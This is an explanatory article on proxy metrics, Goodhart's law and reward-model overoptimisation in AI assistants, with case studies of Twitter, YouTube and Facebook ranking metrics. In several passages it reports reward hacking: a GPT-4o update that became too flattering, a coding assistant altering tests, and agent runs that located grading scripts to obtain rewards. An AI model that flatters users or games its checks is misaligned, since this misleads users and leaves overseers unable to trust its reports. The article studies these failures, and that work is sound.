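# Proxy metrics and user goals in AI assistants: engagement, ratings and retrieval volume

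## What users want from an assistant and what its operator can count

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. An assistant's operator, the company that runs it, wants to know whether users get what they want from it. The operator can rarely observe this directly, so it counts the messages, minutes, ratings, searches and return visits recorded on its servers and treats the counts as evidence of how well the assistant is doing.

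Suppose a traveller whose flight arrived late asks an assistant whether she is entitled to a refund. Her question is typical. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together make up nearly 80% of conversations. A few days later, the operator's log might show six messages, nine minutes of use, four web searches, seven sources shown, one thumbs-up, and a return visit two days after the first.

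Two different users could have produced that log. One got a correct answer, sent off her claim, and came back two days later for help with something else. The other got a confident wrong answer after several follow-up questions, pressed thumbs-up because she liked the tone and the links, and came back because the airline had turned her down. The message count and the minutes can be the same whether a conversation was thorough or muddled. The assistant could have run four searches without finding the rule that applied to her flight, and all seven sources could be about other people's flights. The thumbs-up does record the user's judgement, but she gave it before she had tried the answer out on the airline. The outcome of her claim would show whether the answer helped, but it is decided outside the product, perhaps weeks later, and nobody reports it to the operator.

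A *proxy metric* is an easily recorded quantity used in place of one that is hard to observe. Each of the six numbers in the example can serve as one. *Engagement* is recorded use of a product, such as messages, minutes and return visits. The *user goal* is what the user came for and would still endorse on reflection, in this case a correct answer she can act on. The *measurement gap* is the difference between what the logs record and whether the user reached that goal. Here the same log could come from a success or a failure, so reading it more carefully would not close the gap.

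### Four senses of "what the user wants"

That definition of a user goal involves a choice, because "what the user wants" has several meanings, which can differ within a single conversation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things that a designer could try to match an AI system to: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, the person's interests, and moral values. The first four are versions of what the person wants, while interests and moral values concern what is good for someone or what is right, regardless of what she wants.

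The *literal request* is what the user asks for, exactly as worded. "Sometimes" is a true answer to the traveller's question but doesn't help her. Gabriel illustrates the danger of literal readings with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for. Gabriel also cites a program that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going round in circles, and never finished the race. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, says that a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, while one who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content.

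A request also has a *purpose* behind its wording. The traveller may want the money, or she may want to know whether a claim is worth an evening of paperwork, and the best answer depends on which. Anthropic calls this the user's final goals. Its example is a programmer who asks for a fix to one bug but wants the whole program to work, so the assistant should mention any other bugs it notices. Gabriel points out that purposes can also rest on mistakes. The traveller might be set on a refund from the airline when her travel insurance would pay more.

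The *preference shown by behaviour*, which economists call revealed preference, is what an observer infers from what a person does, such as whether they click, stay or come back. It is practical because behaviour is the data an operator has. Gabriel objects partly on technical grounds: many different sets of wants would explain the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the wants without further assumptions. A traveller who closes the window after one reply may be satisfied or may have given up. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a strong preference for the present over the future, and they lower their wants to match what they have learned to expect. Someone who has only ever had vague answers from assistants may be content with another one.

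*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that aligning a system with revealed preferences is not enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models this problem formally in media consumption. The model's platform wants its users to benefit but sees only their engagement, and users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want. Some users then have long sessions that benefit them very little.

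The last is the *judgement on reflection*, which is what the traveller would think of the conversation if she knew how her claim had turned out and had time to consider it. Gabriel's nearest category is informed preference, what a person would want if she were rational and had the facts. Anthropic applies a similar test to reliance on its assistant, accepting the kinds that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if she has said that she wants to improve her skills, writing it for her may be a disservice.

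To infer a user's reflective judgement, an observer has to correct the preferences the user shows, and the problem is that somebody must choose the correction. An operator that discounts a thumbs-up because the user would feel differently later is claiming to know the user's mind better than the user does. That claim will sometimes be right, but it is also how paternalism starts, and Anthropic's document warns against paternalism in the same passage that asks for attention to long-term wellbeing.

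The assistant also helps form the preferences that its operator measures. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that judging systems by whether they satisfy expressed preferences cannot distinguish those that respect people's agency from those that win compliance by shaping what people want. If the traveller arrives wanting a refund but leaves content with a voucher because the assistant made the refund sound hopeless, her contentment is poor evidence that the assistant served her.

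Of these four senses, the log records the literal request word for word and behaviour in great detail. The other two, purpose and reflective judgement, make up a user goal as defined above. The operator has to infer the purpose from text that may never mention it, and users usually haven't formed a reflective judgement by the time the session ends.

Recorded preferences still have some value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a middle position that seems sensible: people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about these and can serve as proxies for them, but should not be the target themselves. How much information they carry varies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises treating all human feedback uniformly, which gives a deep moral commitment the same standing as a surface preference. The operator's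 log likewise records a thumbs-up for a correct answer and a thumbs-up for a friendly one as the same entry.

### Why operators use proxies anyway

Checking directly whether an answer helped the user takes a lot of work. A reviewer would need the traveller's itinerary and a good knowledge of the rules to tell whether the answer she got was correct. Someone would also have to contact her a month later, and hope she replied, to find out whether it was usable. An operator can do this for a sample of conversations, but hardly for all of them, and the results would arrive too late to help decide whether to keep last week's change.

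Logs, by contrast, are a by-product of running the service. They cost little more than storage, are available the same day, and cover every user, except for ratings, which only some people give. They are often informative too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. When there are many ratings, the ambiguity of any one matters little. If the share of thumbs-down doubles overnight, something has probably broken, whatever each user meant. More generally, according to Ribbonfarm's *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), metrics are popular because people can build rules on them and the rules often work.

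An operator still relies on proxies when it uses measures other than its logs. Before a release, OpenAI also runs its models through fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and other subjects, and it describes these evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users.

### Where a metric acts on an assistant

A number on a dashboard affects the traveller only when a company uses it to train the model, choose between versions of the product, or direct the people who build it.

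In training, the metric acts as a *reward signal*. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then on examples of good responses. After that they commonly use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, the reward signal. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT's training, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' system rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

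The relative weights matter as much as the list. Suppose the reward *R* has only two parts, correctness *c* and appeal to users *a*, each between 0 and 1, and that *R* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*a*. Suppose also that a careful answer to the traveller scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for appeal, while a breezy assurance that she will get her money scores 0.4 and 0.9. With *w* at 0.7, the careful answer has the higher reward, 0.78 to 0.55. With *w* at 0.3, the assurance does, 0.75 to 0.62. The order flips at about 0.44, so changing *w* can change which answer training would push the model towards.

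Companies often choose between versions by comparing the metric in an *A/B test*, an experiment on live users. The operator randomly assigns people to the current version, A, or a candidate, B, and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average apart from the version they use, so a difference too large for chance suggests that the change caused it. Suppose each group has 10,000 users, and 41% of group A and 43% of group B return within a week. Chance would typically produce a gap of around 0.7 percentage points between two identical versions, so a gap of two points is good evidence that B brings more people back. It doesn't show why they return, and if the traveller whom the airline turned down was in group B, that return would count in B's favour too.

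OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Positive results led it to launch an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

A metric set as a *target for a product team* affects the product earlier and less visibly, by influencing what the team thinks of building. An A/B test can only choose among versions that somebody has already built. If a company asks its designers and engineers to raise weekly return visits by the autumn, they might think of adding a reminder, a suggested next question under every answer, or a better search tool.

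OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, though the piece does not mention targets for particular teams. Return visits can be counted directly from logs, while learning whether users did what they came for requires another method, so return visits are easier to use under a deadline.

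### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts its history in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up the money in an economy) that had shown the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances explained part of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described Britain's experience with the monetary policy it adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

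At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for control purposes. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its research from 1969 to 1990, identifies his paper on the British experience as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. Goodhart later called the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

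The version that most people now quote comes from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, phrased it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are more absolute than Goodhart's own claim that the regularity tends to collapse. His claim fits assistants better, because a thumbs-down can still reveal faults after an operator has started to train on it.

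Goodhart's explanation is that people who are given a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, retell a perhaps apocryphal Soviet cartoon in which a nail factory meets its annual quota, set in tons, by making one enormous nail. Training an assistant can produce a similar result without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever scores well. Goodhart also noticed that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation in order to claim success. An operator that has promised growth in return visits similarly has little reason to ask how many users came back because the first answer was wrong.

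## Why optimising a proxy stops helping the user

Several mechanisms can make a measure fail once it becomes a target, and not all of them leave the user worse off. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can see only a proxy *M*, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on *M*, with a higher threshold meaning harder optimisation. Here the regulator is the assistant's operator, which may be accepting a single answer, a newly trained model or a change to the product.

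### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the operator's system drafts several answers to the traveller's question about her refund and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. The predictions are partly accurate but include random error, which has probably inflated the top draft's score. That draft will usually be worse than its score suggests, though better than one picked at random. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest of the four to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can lower the top draft's score to correct for it.

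*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This may happen because the operator relied on too simple a rule. If its raters saw answers of 50 to 300 words and the longer ones were better, a system trained on their ratings might treat extra length as always good and send the traveller an essay-length answer. The relationship can also change at a boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. People may check a short answer but rate a very long one on its appearance, so their ratings stop tracking quality when answers get very long.

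*Causal* Goodhart arises when the operator intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and so changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Suppose good answers satisfy users, and satisfied users press thumbs-up. Flattery also satisfies users, so it raises the thumbs-up count without improving the answers. A pop-up asking for a thumbs-up can raise the count directly. The operator might also act on a common cause of the proxy and the goal. Easy questions lead to both correct answers and good ratings, so steering users towards them raises both, but the remaining differences in ratings are then less closely related to correctness.

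*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that handles flight claims for a fee might learn which features make an assistant cite a page, then fill its own pages with them. Incentives can produce the same effect. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. Similarly, a coding assistant rewarded for passing tests might learn to alter the tests.

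### Selecting on a noisy proxy

Noise alone does less damage than one might expect. Suppose the system drafts 100 answers to the traveller and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose also that proxy and goal scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, each measured in standard deviations from its average, so an average draft scores 0 on both. Both scores then follow bell curves, and a draft's expected goal score is the correlation times its proxy score, however high the proxy score is. The highest of 100 draws averages about 2.5, so the chosen draft scores, on average, about 2.5 on the proxy and 1.25 on the goal.

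The user gains, but by less than the proxy score indicates. A proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal if it equals the goal plus independent noise with three times the goal's variance. Measured in standard deviations of the goal, the chosen draft then scores about 5 above average on the proxy but is only 1.25 better on the goal, and noise accounts for the other three-quarters of the apparent gain. A perfect proxy would have found a draft 2.5 better. About one time in twelve, the chosen draft is worse than a typical one. Choosing from more drafts still helps on average. The draft with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 scores about 1.62 on the goal, and the highest out of 10,000 scores about 1.93.

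### Large errors and broken patterns

That steady gain depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Suppose the proxy works as before, except that a fault gives the top score to one draft in a thousand, whatever its quality. The fault rarely matters when there are ten drafts, but with 1,000, at least one draft probably triggers it, and the winner is then no better than a random draft. The table shows the winner's average goal score with and without the fault.

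| Drafts | Goal score, normal error only | Goal score, with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The fault is a crude model of *heavy-tailed* error, in which the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent error. They prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal score of items selected for exceeding a proxy threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy score almost always comes from a very large error, which carries no information about quality. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal score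 rises indefinitely. The outcome is worse when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that proxy and goal are then negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Developers often try to limit such errors by penalising a model for behaving differently from the original model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the assistant to score well on it. They commonly reduce the score by a multiple of the *KL divergence*, Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), where *P*(*x*) is the new model's probability of giving answer *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour becomes more different.

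Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average reward by about 1 by giving an answer scored at 1,000 once in a thousand replies and leaving its other replies unchanged. Suppose the original model gave answers with scores that high one time in a billion, as it would if the chance of exceeding a score *x* were 1/*x*³. The change would then produce a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, such answers would be so improbable that the same change would produce a divergence of about 500. With a heavy tail, aiming for even higher scores even less often brings the divergence towards zero. So for any average reward, however high, there is a possible model that reaches it with almost no divergence from the original and no improvement in real quality.

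Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) on each model, and 16,000 replies from a chat model on the larger one. The score distributions looked mostly bell-shaped, though the larger model's distribution on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Giving the best of these in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of over 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search found no sign of heavy tails, but it covered too few of the possible strings to rule them out.

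Thin-tailed error is not enough for safety, because the guarantee also requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes unbiased, thin-tailed errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Its highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, so the quality of the top-scoring answers cannot keep rising. They expect the errors of real reward models to depend on quality too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since offered a formalisation that does not assume independence.

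The normal example also assumed that the relationship between proxy and goal stays linear at all values of the proxy. Let an answer's quality be *x* − *x*²/10, where *x* is its length in hundreds of words, and let the raters see only answers evenly spread between 50 and 300 words. Among those answers, the correlation between length and quality is above 0.99. A straight line fitted to them predicts a quality of about 6.8 at 1,000 words, but the true figure is 0, worse than any answer in the data. Length fails here even though its correlation with quality is much higher than the 0.5 that served the user well in the earlier example. The correlation in an operator's existing logs is therefore a poor guide to how far the operator can optimise a proxy.

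### Overoptimisation of reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm, working at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

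They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, as in the traveller example. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Under both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. They call this *overoptimisation*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two simple curves fitted the gold score *R*:

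- best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α determines how much the gold score gains from optimisation at first, and β how quickly the gain erodes. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-n and *d* = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = 2 with a gold score of 1. This corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With 60,000 answers, *d* is about 3.2 and the gold score drops to about 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000 and found that it predicted well.

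Gao and colleagues also prove a general form of the normal-selection result, which implies that the gold score would always rise with the proxy score if independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem. The gold score fell, so there must be another cause, and they mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They had seen models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Kwa and colleagues found thin tails in open reward models, so they attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. The two explanations are compatible, since a proxy that fails on unusual answers is likely to make errors related to their quality.

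Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline and raised the gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score, but it peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence, so its effect was much like that of stopping the training early. This last finding could be sensitive to the training settings.

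One riddle from the experiments also shows the limits of the gold score. The riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100, a remark about a tornado, scored higher on the proxy but far lower on the gold model, which is an example of overoptimisation. But the best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored higher than the sponge on both. The gold model is itself a proxy for people, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses the gap between the labels and what people really want, a gap that widens when users' momentary choices conflict with their considered ones.

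Their coefficients describe models from 2022 and should not be applied to today's assistants. Their caveat about adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, has also dated. They did not expect their results to capture it because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that the curves might break down once models were. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a benchmark, Terminal-Wrench, that includes 3,632 runs in which AI agents obtained the reward for a computing task through a hack. In the hacks that a detector caught, typical commands searched for the scripts that check the work. Prompts had told the agents to cheat, so the runs are evidence that agents can cheat but weak evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

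### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can measure accurately and still do harm by omitting things the user values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values, only some of which the proxy includes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy counts only the first two. Total utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

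Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which uses the whole budget and gives a total of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is then at 10 and can still rise, so the system continues. If no attribute can go below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0. The proxy is then at its maximum of 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1 as well, which is lower than at the start.

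Their main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Even in the state with the highest proxy score among those with acceptable utility, the system can raise the score slightly by taking a little from an attribute the proxy omits, since losses there don't lower the score. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the acceptable states, so a system that pursues them will end up with unacceptable utility.

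The result depends heavily on its conditions. More of any attribute must always be better and always use up resources. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough to do the damage; in the example, the loss was limited because the attribute could not fall below zero. The system must also pursue the proxy all the way to its maximum. An assistant meets some of these conditions. Its answers have limited room, so more reassurance can mean fewer caveats, and accuracy can fall a long way. But its developers stop training at some point, usually well short of any maximum.

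Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) had similar reservations. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, lists among their concerns how far the results apply to current real-world settings. One reviewer summarised the theorem as showing, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. That is a fair summary of what the theorem requires, but it omits that the system heads for such a region because the proxy doesn't penalise it for going there.

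### Unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines exactly when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and for an assistant it is the model itself. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such switch exists, they are *unhackable*.

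Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, because it never ranks a plan that is worse for the owner above a better one.

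This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that counts attic and bedroom gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.9 from the second. A language model picks its words at random according to probabilities, so the class that includes random policies is the natural one for an assistant.

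Skalse and colleagues prove that the example is typical. If all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable (raising it never lowers the true reward) only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. A policy's expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Unless one of these conditions holds, some change in those frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The proof covers settings with finitely many situations and actions. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the choice is restricted to a finite set of policies.

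The definition is very demanding, since a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and say that this weakens their conclusion. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that it is clearly too restrictive, and that a good definition should distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also finds it particularly strict, and proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable over just two policies, the optimised one and a reference one. An operator deciding whether to replace the current version of its assistant often needs to compare only two policies.

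### When raising an imperfect proxy still helps

Proxies can still be useful despite these results. The theorem on unhackability shows that some change in behaviour would raise the proxy while serving the user's goal less well, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes where unlimited optimisation ends. Neither theorem establishes the effect of modestly improving the proxy from an assistant's current level. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, early optimisation raised the gold score, and the model at the peak was better than the starting model.

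Selecting on the proxy most clearly helps in the normal example, where errors are thin-tailed and unrelated to quality. There it helps on average, however strong the selection. When errors lack these properties, moderate selection can still help if it stays among the kinds of answers for which the operator has checked how the proxy relates to quality. Picking the best of five ordinary drafts for the traveller is unlikely to produce a kind of answer the raters never saw, but thousands of rounds of training against the same ratings may well do so.

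Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, within their model, optimising a proxy can help the person under certain conditions. If the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and the proxy scores the rest as the person would, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. If the system can reduce the omitted attributes, small steps still help as long as it wastes nothing and the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. The person can keep gaining from such steps by updating the proxy as priorities shift, before the system has moved too far. In the numerical example, revenue and engagement quality were the right attributes to raise while they were at 1, but the wrong ones after all four attributes had reached 5.

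Deliberately flawed proxies have also produced mixed results. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt constructed flawed rewards for a range of environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, but not in the other four, at least under the optimisation applied there. An operator may find it hard to tell which of these outcomes its own proxy is producing. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score rose both before and after the gold score peaked, and they could locate the peak only because they had the gold score.

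## Clicks, watch time and shares in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show each user. Their operators were optimising engagement years before ChatGPT appeared, and some of the results are now documented. They face the same measurement gap as operators of assistants.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of the code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. The system first collects candidate posts. X describes two sources, the accounts a user follows and a search across the rest of the platform. A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, it works from the user's past behaviour, and its predictions cover liking, replying and lingering as well as signs of displeasure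 such as muting the author or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability *P* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ

Posts with high scores go to the top of the feed. The system then logs the user's reactions and uses them to make its next round of predictions.

The logs soon show whether the user replied, so the platform can use them to correct a bad prediction. It can't correct a bad weight in the same way, because someone has to decide how much a reply is worth. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists values that Twitter published in 2023, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. A reply counted as much as 27 likes. The table applies these weights to three posts with invented probabilities, then repeats the calculation with the reply weight cut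 to 1.

| Post | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Thread explaining a new law | 10% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Provocative claim | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0.57 | 0.07 |

With the published reply weight, the provocative claim ranks first and the photo last. The lower weight reverses the entire order, even though the user and the predictions are the same. All the changes in order occur between reply weights of 2.8 and 4.

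Published weights are only a rough guide to what a platform does. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, called the 2023 release highly redacted and incomplete. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University pointed out that platforms often change their weights. It was pleased that Twitter's formula apparently ignored pausing over a post while scrolling, since people cannot help staring at some things they would never share. But the later version that heise online describes predicts long dwell times.

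### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. Viewers click before they see a video, so ranking by clicks can reward an enticing thumbnail regardless of what follows. YouTube mocked the results ("Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?") in the post that explained why it changed its approach. In March 2012, it began to favour suggestions that increased the time a viewer spent watching on the site, including any videos watched afterwards. It later adjusted its search ranking in the same way.

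Watch time corrected a flaw in view counts. Someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail and leaves after ten seconds adds a full view but almost no watch time. The new measure also made some simple tricks less useful. YouTube told creators that shortening a video to raise the proportion watched would not help, and that lengthening it to add minutes might not either, because the system took the whole viewing session into account.

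YouTube justified the change by saying that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It also said that its partners would earn more, and that it had room to grow because households still watched several hours of television a day. As evidence of success, it reported that people were clicking less and watching more. This shows that the change had the intended effect on viewing, but it is evidence that viewers were happier only if watching more means being happier, which was the claim in question.

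Accounts differ on whether total viewing time rose when YouTube began to emphasize watch time over clicks. YouTube said that it rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that people watched more of each video, 3.95 minutes on average against 3.39 in January, but that total time on the site had fallen along with views. In later years, watch time grew by 50% a year, according to YouTube's account in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. When Fortune (2019) asked about new metrics, YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned watch time, and its executives had begun to talk about rewarding videos for responsibility.

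### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's managers also had doubts about time spent as a metric. In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

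The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for each interaction:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction emoji, or for a reshare with no added text
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare

Hagey and Horwitz report 5 points for a reply to an event invitation and 30 for an RSVP, while Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports 15 for an RSVP. According to Metz, a comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, or roughly five words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for how close the two people were, 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult therefore earned as many points as a five-word condolence, and it earned 9 points even between strangers. Facebook had emphasized emojis before MSI, since The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* dates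 their fivefold weight to 2017.

Facebook put the first version together in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected both what people said they valued and what would get them to post more. Metz quotes a researcher from the non-profit Data & Society who noticed that the document did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

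The change worked as measured by engagement, slowing the decline in comments and mostly raising the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz say time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note that Metz saw lists time spent on the News Feed among the measures that rose. According to one memo, users also considered content from close connections more meaningful.

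Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. An internal analysis that November found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. Internal researchers also reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

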